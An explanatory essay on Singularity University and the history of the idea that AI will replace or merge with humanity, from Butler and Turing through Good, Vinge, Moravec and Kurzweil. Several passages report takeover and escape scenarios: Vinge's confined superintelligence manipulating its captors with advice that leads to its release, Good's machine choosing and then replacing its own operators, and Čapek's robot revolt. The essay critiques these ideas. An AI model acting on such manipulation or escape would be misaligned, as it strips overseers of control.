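# Singularity University and the thesis that AI will supplant or absorb humanity

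## What the Singularity thesis claims

Singularity University is a Silicon Valley company that teaches executives and entrepreneurs about technologies such as AI and biotechnology. Entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and inventor and author Ray Kurzweil founded it in 2008. According to the company, Diamandis proposed the school over dinner after reading Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, and the school took its name from the book. Kurzweil forecasts that accelerating technology will produce machines smarter than people, and that people will then merge with them.

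The Singularity thesis is that AI will inevitably stop being a human tool and will either replace humanity or merge with it. Kurzweil holds one version, and other writers hold versions that contradict his, partly because "singularity" has more than one meaning.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

A technological singularity is a supposed point after which machine intelligence above the human level changes the world too fast for people to predict or direct. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea roughly this form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing, had already used the word, but apparently to mean ordinary progress that keeps accelerating. Vinge's singularity requires the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, but AI is only one way to get there. Computer networks might "wake up" together with their users, or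 people might become superhuman through close links with computers or through biology. A singularity in Vinge's sense could therefore happen without machines replacing people.

In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted the later uses of the word "Singularity" into three ideas, each with a modest and a strong form.

Yudkowsky associates the idea of accelerating change with Kurzweil. In its modest form, advances in technology speed up further advances, so anyone who judges the future by the recent past will expect too little change. In its strong form, progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, and a forecaster can predict with fair precision when AI will arrive.

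Vinge describes the Singularity as a horizon beyond which prediction fails. The modest version of this claim is that a world containing minds smarter than ours will differ in kind from anything before it. The strong version is that nobody can predict that world at all, because only an equally smart mind could work out what a smarter mind will do. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To know its next move, you would have to play chess at its level. The example also shows a weakness in the strong version, since a spectator who cannot guess a single move can still expect Deep Blue to win.

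An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI improves AI, each round making the next one faster or larger. Yudkowsky names the mathematician I. J. Good and himself as its advocates. The strong form requires each improvement to set off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is one half, a first improvement leads to about one more in total and the process dies out. If the average is above one, the process keeps growing until it reaches a physical limit.

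The modest forms support one another, but the strong forms conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI to the year 2099. This contradicts both the horizon, beyond which no forecast should work, and the explosion, in which progress would be faster than the old curve predicts. The Singularity thesis also conflicts with the horizon. "AI will replace humanity or merge with it" is a prediction about what happens beyond the horizon, so nobody can consistently make it while calling that future unknowable.

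People still use these different meanings when they argue about the singularity. When Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said in July 2026 that we are now in the singularity, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter replied in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) that current AI neither repeatedly improves itself nor exceeds human intelligence. They used Vinge's definition. Altman expects gradual change as AI takes on more research and coding, without one dramatic breakthrough, according to Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026).

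### Six claims inside the thesis

The thesis is easier to judge in parts:

1. Technological progress accelerates.
2. Machines will exceed human intelligence.
3. Machines will improve themselves.
4. AI will stop being a tool.
5. AI will supplant people, or people will merge with it.
6. Nobody can prevent any of this.

Kurzweil's case for acceleration starts from computing. He told the radio programme Science Friday that computing had improved at the same exponential pace for 81 years, while the hardware changed from relays to transistors to integrated circuits. A constant exponential pace does not establish his further claim that the rate of improvement itself rises, and progress in computing is only weak evidence about medicine or transport.

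Claims about machines exceeding human intelligence usually concern superintelligence, a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A pocket calculator doesn't qualify, because it outperforms people only at arithmetic. A single system that gave better legal, medical and financial advice than the best specialist in each field would come close. Vinge distinguished a mind like ours running much faster from a mind of a better kind. He doubted that speed alone would bring as deep a change, because a dog's mind run at high speed for a thousand years might never reach a human insight.

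Two objections concern the concept of superintelligence itself. In the University of Sydney article, Riemer and Peter argue that humans and machines can't be ranked on a single scale, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. That is a good reason to distrust a single score for intelligence, but it is a weaker objection to a task-by-task definition, because a system could surpass people on one task after another without any common scale. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI should be compared with people who use AI, and that it has no meaningful lead over them. They accept chess as an exception, because a human who teams up with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. They expect few real-world tasks to resemble chess, and much of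 the dispute over superintelligence depends on whether they are right.

Self-improvement can mean that a running system alters itself or that one AI system builds the next. Riemer and Peter deny that today's AI does the first, because a language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while people use it, and a smarter model requires a new training run. *When AI builds itself*, from the AI company Anthropic, concerns the second kind, in which systems could fully build their own successors without any model changing its own weights. Fixed weights therefore don't prevent an intelligence explosion. People's role in starting and directing each round of training is a more serious barrier, for as long as it lasts.

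Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, and the chip production loop has the longest because it requires new factories. Someone could accept that AI can improve its own software and still doubt that this would be enough for an intelligence explosion.

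A tool is a system that acts only when used, for a purpose its user sets, and leaves the decision to the user. With a satellite navigator, for example, the driver picks the destination and decides whether to follow the suggested route. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. An agent asked to arrange a weekend in Lisbon within a budget might compare flights, book one and, if that flight is cancelled, book another without checking with the user.

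The traveller still chose Lisbon, so an agent can take over the choice of means while a person keeps the choice of ends. The claim that "AI will stop being a tool" might refer to either choice. Riemer and Peter stress the ends. They write that even an agent acts on a goal that people supply, and that software outside the model has to feed that goal back in at every step. Vinge expected machines to go further, and wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge's comparison holds only if intelligent beings have purposes of their own because they are intelligent. Riemer and Peter instead trace human goals to the situation of creatures who must eat, sleep and belong. If they are right, a system could become very capable without any ends of its own, though it could still pursue a badly chosen human goal by means that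 nobody approved.

Supplanting means AI taking humanity's place in work, decisions or existence, by force or by gradual displacement. Evidence that AI will replace people at work is not evidence that it will end their existence. A country could lose most of its paid jobs to machines and still elect its government. Merging means people joining with AI through brain-computer interfaces, gradual replacement of brain tissue, or mind uploading, which is the copying or moving of a person's mind into a computer. The thesis allows only these two outcomes and leaves out a future in which people go on using AI as a tool, so it needs a separate argument that AI cannot remain one.

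Vinge argued that competition makes the Singularity inevitable, because every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that a country which bans it merely lets someone else get there first. But he claimed only that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". His essay allows that it might never happen, for instance if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed and hardware stops improving before it catches up. Vinge also thought that even if the Singularity was unavoidable, people could still influence the starting conditions, and therefore how bad the result would be.

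### Kurzweil, Moravec and Narayanan

Kurzweil's version of the thesis combines accelerating technology and superhuman intelligence with a merger of humans and AI. MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025) reports a lecture at MIT in which he set out the steps. He expects robots the size of molecules to enter the brain through its capillaries in the 2030s and connect it to remote computers. By 2045, he expects the merger to be complete and human intelligence to have expanded a millionfold, which he calls the singularity. On this view, AI stops being a separate tool and becomes part of its user. Kurzweil does not treat every outcome as fixed, and told the audience that humanity is "not doomed to fail" at controlling the risks.

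Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected machine descendants to take over from humans. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes robots that begin as "literal-minded slaves" and gain abilities decade by decade, first learning, then simulating their surroundings, then reasoning. As they become more competent, they make more of their own decisions and slowly develop their own purposes. By about 2050 they could replace people in every essential task, running companies and doing research while humans live on an Earth that resembles a nature preserve. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), an article on a later book by Moravec, describes robot corporations that people own only in name.

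Moravec welcomed this prospect. The 1991 essay divides human heredity into a biological half, passed on through DNA, and a cultural half, passed from mind to mind. Robots would carry on the cultural half as "the children of our minds". In a 1995 remark held in Elon University's archive of predictions, Moravec said that robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. The analogy may change how readers feel about the outcome, but the machines would still supplant humanity. Moravec accepted this replacement for the species, and also accepted uploading for individuals who wished to keep up. In a thought experiment, a robot surgeon copies a conscious patient's brain into a computer one thin layer at a time, removing each layer once the simulation matches it, until the mind runs entirely on the machine.

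In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of the thesis but reject its conclusion. They agree that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely and that AI might one day speed up research on AI methods without limit, but they deny that greater capability automatically gives AI power. Companies must first build applications, and organisations must then reorganise their work around them, which took decades with electricity. Meanwhile, people can restrict a system's access, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs. In their view, AI remains a tool under human control, and a growing share of human work consists of controlling it.

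Narayanan and Vinge disagree most directly about competition. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that races to cut corners on safety are an old problem, which regulation brought under control in industries such as aviation and meatpacking. But they leave military AI out of their analysis, and that is where Vinge's argument is strongest. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) also said that their whole view is correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity", which is what believers in the intelligence explosion expect.

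### Which evidence bears on which claim

People can accept some of the six claims and reject others, so evidence for one does not necessarily support another. A faster chip, for example, supports the claim of acceleration but provides almost no evidence about whether a mind can survive being copied.

| Kind of evidence | What it can reach |
|---|---|
| Texts by proponents and critics | What people claimed, when, and for what reasons; the truth of none of the six |
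| Records of Singularity University | What the institution taught and did; the truth of none of the six |
| Theory | Self-improvement: whether an explosion follows from stated assumptions |
| Long-run data on technology and economies | Acceleration |
| Scored forecasts and expert surveys | How far to trust dates for acceleration and superhuman intelligence |
| Measurements of AI systems | Superhuman intelligence, task by task; AI's share in improving AI |
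| Observed behaviour of AI agents | Whether AI still works as a tool |
| Economic data | Supplanting in work, but not in decisions or existence |
| Brain science | Whether merging is feasible |
| Studies of the thesis as a belief | Why people find it convincing, including its air of inevitability |

Inevitability is the hardest of the six claims to test, because past events cannot prove that a future one is unavoidable. Vinge's argument from competition is easier to check. If governments or companies have ever held back a technology that promised them a large advantage, then competition does not always overcome restraint, and the claim needs further support.

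## The texts that built the idea, from Samuel Butler to Ray Kurzweil

Writers began predicting that machines would take over from people about 130 years before Vinge's essay. Their texts show who borrowed from whom and how the claims changed, but not whether the claims are true, because repeating a prediction does not make it more likely. Agreement among famous thinkers is weaker evidence if they read one another, because they did not reach the conclusion independently.

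### Butler and Turing on machines taking control

In June 1863 the Christchurch newspaper The Press printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter from Samuel Butler, an English writer who was farming sheep in New Zealand. He signed it "Cellarius". Darwin had published his theory of evolution less than four years earlier, and Butler applied it to machinery and concluded that humans are creating their own successors. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life, in which usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection. He described the pocket watch as a descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century that may one day drive clocks to extinction. People were also giving machines ever more power to regulate themselves, and Butler thought this power would be to machines what intellect is to humans.

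Butler expected humans to lose their supremacy but survive. They would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and the machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to feed, repair and reproduce them. He admitted that machines might eventually reproduce without help, which would remove their reason for kindness, but he thought this a very remote prospect.

The letter rests on an analogy and on the observation that machines improve much faster than animals. The analogy is weakest as support for Butler's central claim, that the supremacy of machines was only a question of time. If usefulness to people decides which machines survive, the process should produce better tools, just as breeding has produced tamer dogs. Butler demanded that people destroy every machine at once, and argued that if anyone objected that this was impossible, the objection would prove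 our servitude had already begun. But people can depend on something without obeying it, as they depend on wheat.

It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant all this, because his letter also imagines the courtship of steam engines. Two years later he took a different view in the same newspaper. *Lucubratio Ebria*, which *Canterbury Pieces* (1914) reprints beside the first letter, presents machines as extensions of the human body that increase our physical and mental powers. By 1865, Butler had therefore sketched both machines supplanting humans and machines merging with them. He developed the ideas further in his novel *Erewhon* (1872).

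The Czech writer Karel Čapek imagined a more violent ending in *R.U.R.*, a 1920 play about artificial workers who revolt and leave one human alive. In a passage that Hipple (2020) quotes in *Encounters with Emergent Deities*, universities petition for limits on robot production, but the manufacturer's shareholders refuse and governments want more robots for their armies. Čapek thus showed competition keeping people from stopping the danger in time, more than seventy years before Vinge made that argument.

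Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, gave the prediction some technical content. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk on the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*, Turing (1951) disputed the common belief that nobody can make a machine think for them. He proposed to build a fairly simple machine and then educate it. A schoolmaster who knew nothing of its inner workings would teach it with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. The machine would record its choices and their results, and consult similar cases when choosing again. A random element would keep its experiences from fully determining its behaviour. Late in its education, the machine might investigate its own rule for making choices.

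Almost the whole talk concerns how such a machine could learn. Turing discussed a takeover only in his last paragraph, after assuming for the sake of argument that thinking machines are possible. He thought they would soon outstrip us because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should expect them to take control "at some stage", as in Butler's *Erewhon*. Turing gave no date and did not describe life under the machines, though he expected intellectuals to have plenty to do trying to keep up. He gave reasons for thinking that machines would become cleverer than people, but his only support for the claim that they would then take control was the reference to Butler's novel.

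In another passage from 1951, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), Turing imagined people keeping the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments. Even then, he wrote, we should feel "greatly humbled" as a species.

### Von Neumann's remark and Good's condition

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary of von Neumann, who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend and fellow mathematician Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how technology and ways of life were changing ever faster. These changes seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as we know them. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally. Near an essential singularity, the function's values don't settle towards any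 limit, not even infinity.

Many accounts of the singularity start from this sentence, but it supports very little. Ulam was paraphrasing from memory, gave no date for the conversation, and did not make clear which of them had chosen the word "singularity". The sentence does not mention intelligent machines, or humans being replaced by them or merging with them, and it follows a remark about whether civilisation would go on valuing abstract science. Von Neumann's reputation is not a reason to treat the sentence as a prophecy either. Ulam praised his forecasts of political events before and during the Second World War, but added that von Neumann had wrongly thought a new calamity extremely likely soon after it.

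Von Neumann came closer to the later idea in his work on automata, machines that operate by themselves according to rules. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about dangerous AI, quotes his 1949 lectures. Von Neumann argued that automata below a critical level of complexity can build only automata simpler than themselves. Above that level, they could build more complex and capable ones, and the process could become "explosive". He did not say that the automata would outthink people.

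I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing to break German codes during the war, applied the idea of an explosion to intelligence. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) describes a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and so on. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

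Good's condition leaves room for human control, but it is partly circular because people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so they would already need some reason to trust it. Later copies of the passage sometimes omit the condition. The quotation website organism.earth, for example, ends the sentence after the claim about the last invention, which makes Good's prediction look unconditional.

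Good also believed that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Yet only about four of the paper's nearly sixty pages deal directly with such machines and their value. Much of the rest is about how brains and machines might represent meaning. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declined to guess how later machines, designed by their predecessors, would work.

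Good worried more about control in his other writings, which Muehlhauser also quotes. In 1959 he wrote that the explosion could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of humanity, and that the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving people. By 1970 he doubted that operators could just switch off the power. He thought the machine might recommend its own operators, choosing older men with no fear of losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He proposed an association to study the consequences and safeguards.

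### Vinge's two routes

Vinge wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored in March 1993. He quoted Ulam and Good, and cited Moravec's estimate of when computers would match the brain's computing power. Turing had earlier cited Butler. These writers agree partly because the later ones drew on the earlier ones, so counting them as independent sources would exaggerate the support for their argument.

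Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He gave specific years because an acquaintance had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing for thirty years.

Vinge kept Good's condition when he quoted the passage, but he did not believe people could meet it. He compared a confined superintelligence to a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over several years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom, and Vinge expected the superintelligence to do the same. He argued that building rules into its mind would not help either, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than unrestricted rivals, and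 competition would favour the rivals.

Both arguments depend on assumptions that Vinge did not defend. The confined machine escapes only if it tries to and its captors act on advice they can't check. Safe machines lose the competition only if safety always reduces ability, but customers often pay more for a machine that behaves predictably.

Much of Vinge's essay discusses reaching the Singularity through ever closer links between people and computers, which he called intelligence amplification. He thought this was probably easier than building an AI from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in designing a human mind. He suggested that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. His proposed projects included human-computer teams at chess tournaments and software that helps groups think better together.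 He thought the Internet was progressing fastest and might bring on the Singularity before anything else did.

Vinge was more cautious about connecting computers directly to the brain. A link carrying 100 bits per second would help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only through menus. The optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but engineers would have to place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision. Adding a fast channel beside the brain's existing ones would be far harder. He suggested giving animal embryos the extra connections while their brains were forming.

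Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would prove safer than building AI, but he could not convince himself. Evolution has taught people to treat competition as deadly, so enhanced humans might become a sinister elite, and a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder. Even the best outcome, in which humans become their own successors, troubled him, because a mind that lives indefinitely has to keep growing and may end up with little fellow feeling for the person it once was. If he was right, merging with machines could also replace humans, but more slowly.

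In a 2012 lecture at Singularity University that Hipple quotes, Vinge still allowed for both routes, saying that technology might soon let us "create or become" creatures that surpass humans in every aspect of intelligence. Moravec mostly expected us to create such creatures, whereas Kurzweil expects us to become them.

### Moravec's heirs

*Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988), Moravec's best-known book, came out five years before Vinge's essay and predicted that machines would equal humans within forty years. Like Butler, Moravec told an evolutionary story, but his machines would not need people, whereas Butler's did and so had to look after them. In passages that organism.earth collects, Moravec argued that machines will eventually maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help, and that human culture will then no longer need human bodies. He called this a genetic takeover, and described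 a future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

The forecast rested mainly on the falling cost of computing. *No Loyalty to DNA*, Leithauser's (1989) review of the book for The New Yorker, reports Moravec's calculation that the computation a dollar could buy had increased a trillionfold since the start of the century. But Moravec judged that the largest supercomputers of the day only matched the one-gram brain of a mouse. He built robots, and knew they were weakest at seeing and grasping. Engineers could program a machine to play expert chess more easily than they could get it to move the pieces, because animals' ability to see and grasp had developed over a billion years of evolution.

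Leithauser objected that Moravec assumed a mind is a kind of machine and can therefore be duplicated on other hardware. Moravec introduced "pleasure" and "pain" as names for a robot's signals of success and trouble, then dropped the quotation marks and wrote as if robots really felt them. Leithauser concluded that if minds can't be duplicated, most of the book's projections fail. The objection is serious for mind uploading, which requires the copy to be the same person, or at least a conscious being. It matters less for the prediction that machines will take over, because a machine could outcompete people at work or in war without feeling anything.

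Moravec knew his forecast raised the question of why anyone should hurry towards it. In a passage Muehlhauser quotes, he conceded that intelligent machines threaten our existence, but argued that our culture has very little choice. Sooner or later, he argued, a deadly virus, an asteroid or the expanding sun would destroy it, and a larger and more capable culture stands a better chance of surviving. This is a reason to want powerful technology, but it is a reason to accept replacement only for someone who cares more about the culture's survival than about the people who now belong to it.

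He did leave individuals a way to join the machines. Besides the robot surgeon described earlier, he imagined a monitor in the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. A computer would use it to read a person's thoughts, build a model of them and gradually add thoughts of its own. As the brain aged, the computer would take over its lost functions, until the mind ran entirely on the machine. Leithauser pointed out that individuals might escape death this way while humanity as a species disappeared.

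In the late 1990s, *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec* announced an update of *Mind Children* that argued robots would match human intelligence in less than fifty years. This moved Moravec's deadline from about 2028 to the late 2040s.

### Kurzweil's merger

Kurzweil made the merger of humans and machines his central theme, and the subtitles of his books show the change of emphasis. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) is subtitled *When Computers Exceed Human Intelligence*, his 2005 book *When Humans Transcend Biology*, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) *When We Merge with AI*. He had already written in 1999 that by 2099 there would be no clear distinction between humans and computers. In the later books he brought the decisive change forward to 2045, while keeping 2029 as his date for human-level AI. He derives both dates from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, his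 claim that information technology improves at an increasing rate.

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, fitted this forecast into a history of the universe in six epochs, each a stage in the evolution of information:

1. **Physics and chemistry.** Atoms and molecules hold information in their structure.
2. **Biology and DNA.** Living things store information in DNA and copy it when they reproduce.
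3. **Brains.** Animals store information in patterns of nerve activity, so they can learn within a lifetime.
4. **Technology.** Humans put their knowledge into devices, most recently computers.
5. **The merger of human technology with human intelligence.** People join with the machines that they have built.
6. **The universe wakes up.** Intelligence spreads outwards from Earth into the rest of the universe.

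In a video for the website Big Think, Kurzweil said we are in an advanced stage of the fourth epoch. Before the fifth can begin, people still have to create a machine intelligence equal to our own and the nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) to put it inside our bodies and brains.

Kurzweil's figures for the promised expansion differ between his books. Daniel S. Smith, writing for The Times of Israel, quotes the 2005 book as defining the singularity as an expansion of human intelligence "by a factor of trillions". *At the Cusp of a New Epoch* (2024), on the Blog of the APA, quotes a passage from the 2024 book that gives the figure as millions of times the computing power that biology gave us. The two figures may measure different things, since intelligence and computing power are not the same, and a reader can't treat either as a fixed prediction without knowing what Kurzweil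 is measuring.

Kurzweil puts four stages of history and two forecasts into one numbered list of epochs, which makes the forecasts look like a continuation of the history. But the first four epochs don't make the fifth necessary. Even someone who accepts the pattern could draw Moravec's conclusion that machines will supplant humans, because Moravec also described information moving from genes to brains to machines. Kurzweil can answer that brains did not abolish DNA, but many species that had DNA are extinct, so an earlier kind of information can survive without the creatures that carried it.

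Moravec and Kurzweil disagree more about which technology will lead than about what a person is. Moravec held that a person is a pattern that could continue in other material, a view he called the pattern-identity position. Kurzweil has to assume something similar, because otherwise a mind that came to run mostly on computers would no longer be the human who started the process. On this view, the machines will be us, provided people can add AI to themselves as fast as engineers improve it elsewhere.

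Kurzweil's own timetable makes this difficult because it puts human-level AI before the devices that link brains to computers, and well before the complete merger. For years, machines at least as intelligent as people would exist separately from them. If the brain technology ran late while AI kept improving, Moravec's machine heirs could arrive long before Kurzweil's merged humans.

Both versions still have followers. In *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, Spinney (2026) reports an AI researcher's account of a Silicon Valley dinner. The host told his guests, who all worked in AI, that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, and that they could upload their consciousness instead. The story is second-hand and anonymous. The host's claim combines Moravec's idea of children of the mind with Kurzweil's hope of personal survival.

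### How the idea gained organisations

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, originally to speed up the arrival of advanced AI. He then came to believe that a superintelligence would be dangerous unless its designers worked out in advance how to make it safe, and by the middle of the decade the institute had turned to that danger. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. It traces the idea of such an explosion to Good and says that Vinge and Kurzweil later called it the Singularity. That isn't quite accurate, since Kurzweil had defined the singularity as a merger, and the mismatch soon became a practical problem for the institute.

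In 2006 Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit, which became the institute's annual conference. Speakers at the first Summit, at Stanford University, included doubters such as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the environmental writer Bill McKibben. Vinge, Kurzweil and Diamandis all spoke at the 2008 Summit in San Jose. For several years, people who feared the singularity and people who looked forward to it spoke at the same conference and used the same term.

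By 2012 the word "singularity" had become a burden to the institute. Muehlhauser (2012), who then ran it, began a chapter on the intelligence explosion by listing claims popularly associated with the word that he did not intend to defend. He argued more narrowly that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and a good chance that an intelligence explosion would then follow. He thought the explosion would benefit humanity enormously if people could control it, but might otherwise destroy everything we value. He did not promise a merger with machines or give a date such as 2045.

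In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit and the Singularity Institute name to Singularity University. The following month the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and concentrated on research into making superintelligent AI safe. In effect it had taken up Good's condition, and was looking for a way to control the machine without relying on the machine's own advice.

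The university had taken up Kurzweil's claim about acceleration instead. The executives and entrepreneurs who took its courses wanted to know which industries fast-improving technologies would create or ruin, and how soon. Hipple quotes the university's description of itself as a community "using exponential technologies to tackle the world's biggest challenges". The university applies the term to fields such as AI, robotics and biotechnology, which it says improve exponentially. It thus describes AI as something people use for their own purposes, a relationship that would end if the Singularity thesis were correct.

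## What Singularity University taught and became

### From a space school to Singularity University

Diamandis modelled Singularity University on a school he had already started. In 1987 he and two friends, Bob Richards and Todd Hawley, launched the International Space University, which runs an intensive summer course on space. According to Popular Science's *Greetings From Future Camp*, a reporter's account of Singularity University's first summer, Diamandis read *The Singularity Is Near* and shared it with Richards. They discussed adding Kurzweil's ideas to the space course, then decided the ideas warranted a separate university. Diamandis approached Kurzweil in late 2007, and by mid-2008 they had hired two people to help design the school.

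On 20 September 2008 the founders met at NASA's Ames Research Center in Mountain View, California, where they recruited sponsors, including Google, and agreed on an outline of the curriculum. Kurzweil announced the school at the TED conference in February 2009, which is why some accounts give 2009 as the founding year. Ames agreed to lease space in its research park to the school. Diamandis's *Founding of the Singularity University* (HuffPost, 2009) names Google and the venture capital firm ePlanet Ventures as corporate founders, along with twelve individual backers. Nokia, the software company Autodesk and the biotechnology company Genentech joined later.

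### The first summer

The first Graduate Studies Program ran from 29 June to 28 August 2009. About 1,200 people applied, and the school took 40 students from 13 countries. The fee was $25,000, but 25 of the 40 had full or partial scholarships, according to Singularity University's *SU names GSP-09 students* (2009). The other 15 would have brought in at most $375,000, so the school relied on sponsors from the start.

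Students lived at Ames and took no tests and wrote no papers. Their nine weeks had three parts:

1. **Lectures.** For ten hours a day, specialists introduced exponential technologies such as AI and nanotechnology.
2. **Tracks.** Each student followed a chosen subject, such as forecasting or policy, law and ethics. The class then split into four teams.
3. **Projects.** Each team planned a venture that could affect a billion people within ten years and could begin almost at once.

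The lectures covered many subjects quickly. Diamandis recalled that in one four-hour stretch, students heard Vint Cerf on the origins of the Internet, Ralph Merkle on nanotechnology and the astronaut Dan Barry on risk in space exploration. One of the ten fields of study combined AI, robotics and cognitive computing. The others included energy, biotechnology and finance.

Diamandis said that humans had evolved to think "locally" and "linearly", and that the school would teach them to think "globally" and "exponentially". The difference between linear and exponential growth is easy to underestimate. Thirty steps of one metre cover thirty metres, but if the first step is one metre and each step is twice as long as the last, thirty steps cover more than a billion metres. The arithmetic is correct, but the lesson helps only with things that keep doubling.

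The project rules pushed students towards existing technology, since a team could hardly start at once with technology that had yet to be built. One team designed a service called Gettaround, which let owners rent out their cars when they were idle. In a weekend the team built an iPhone app that showed where cars were available and unlocked them remotely. Sarah Sclarsic, a medical student on the team, told Popular Science that they had chosen transport because, unlike cancer or poverty, it was a problem existing technology could deal with. The project soon raised $250,000 from private investors and became the car-sharing company Getaround.

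Another team, Acasa, proposed to print houses by squeezing concrete from a moving nozzle. It asked for $10 million and 16 months to build a prototype and get regulatory approval, and a listener called both figures optimistic. The other two teams planned a disaster-response system for handheld devices and a way to build applications for the older mobile networks common in poor countries. None of the four ventures needed a machine smarter than a person, and none came close to reaching a billion people in the following decade.

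Every team showed an exponential curve in its final presentation. Acasa cited exponential advances to suggest that people might one day print buildings from melted moon rock, although the printer could not yet make a roof or a foundation on Earth. The exponential growth of computing power does not show how quickly engineers can learn to print a foundation, and it has even less to do with how quickly a city will approve one.

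The programme returned in 2010 with 80 students from 35 countries, fewer than the 120 Diamandis had hoped for. In *The New York Times explained*, Singularity University's chief executive, Ismail (2010), wrote that students would spend their first week on home energy, clean water, food production and consumer waste. They would learn what others had tried in these areas and what had failed. Half of the ten-week programme would go to team projects.

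### How much of the thesis the school taught

The reporter from Popular Science had expected science-fiction enthusiasts and found practical people who wanted to start businesses. The students still encountered Kurzweil's ideas. In the opening week they watched *Transcendent Man*, a documentary about him, and in a forecasting class a lecturer predicted a full simulation of the human brain by 2018. Yet Salim Ismail, who ran the school, said he had not read any of Kurzweil's books when he took the job. The reporter concluded that the link with Kurzweil was mainly a marketing tool for attracting attention and good teachers.

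On campus, the word "Singularity" also took on a meaning that had nothing to do with machine intelligence. Yonatan Adiri, a student who advised Israel's president, Shimon Peres, predicted that each graduate would have a "Singularity moment" within three to five years. He meant a chance to affect a large number of people, which an ambitious graduate of any business school might also hope for.

Richards told Popular Science that the founders had considered the risk that the name would lead people to call the school the "Church of Ray". In June 2010, after The New York Times published a long article headlined "Merely Human? That's So Yesterday", Ismail accepted that it was factually accurate but complained that its narrow focus might distract readers from the school's core goal of applying technology to global problems.

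Ismail's reply also comes closest, among the school's early statements, to defending the thesis. He thought the technologies were probably coming "whether people like them or not", so people should study their risks as well as their benefits. He added that even someone who considers the most dramatic changes unlikely should want a place to study them, because their effects would be so large. That is a good reason to study such changes, but it does not make them more likely, and it applies equally to a future in which AI remains a tool.

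Margarita Boenig-Liptsin and Benjamin Hurlbut, two scholars of science and society, later examined the school in "Technologies of Transcendence at Singularity University," a chapter in *Perfecting Human Futures* (edited by Hurlbut and Tirosh-Samuelson, 2016). The abstract reports a view shared by people inside and outside the school, that it is not about the Singularity and is not a university. The abstract adds that the school does not teach transhumanism as such. Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to go beyond human biological limits.

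The book treats visions of the technological future as evidence about the values of the people who hold them. This approach can explain why a future appeals to someone without settling whether it will arrive. For their chapter, Boenig-Liptsin and Hurlbut drew on the school's blog and curriculum pages, Kurzweil's writings and press reports. They also cited Sheila Jasanoff's work on sociotechnical imaginaries, the shared visions of a desirable future that people expect science and technology to bring about. The chapter's title suggests that they saw some of transhumanism's hopes in the school's work, even though its courses did not teach transhumanism.

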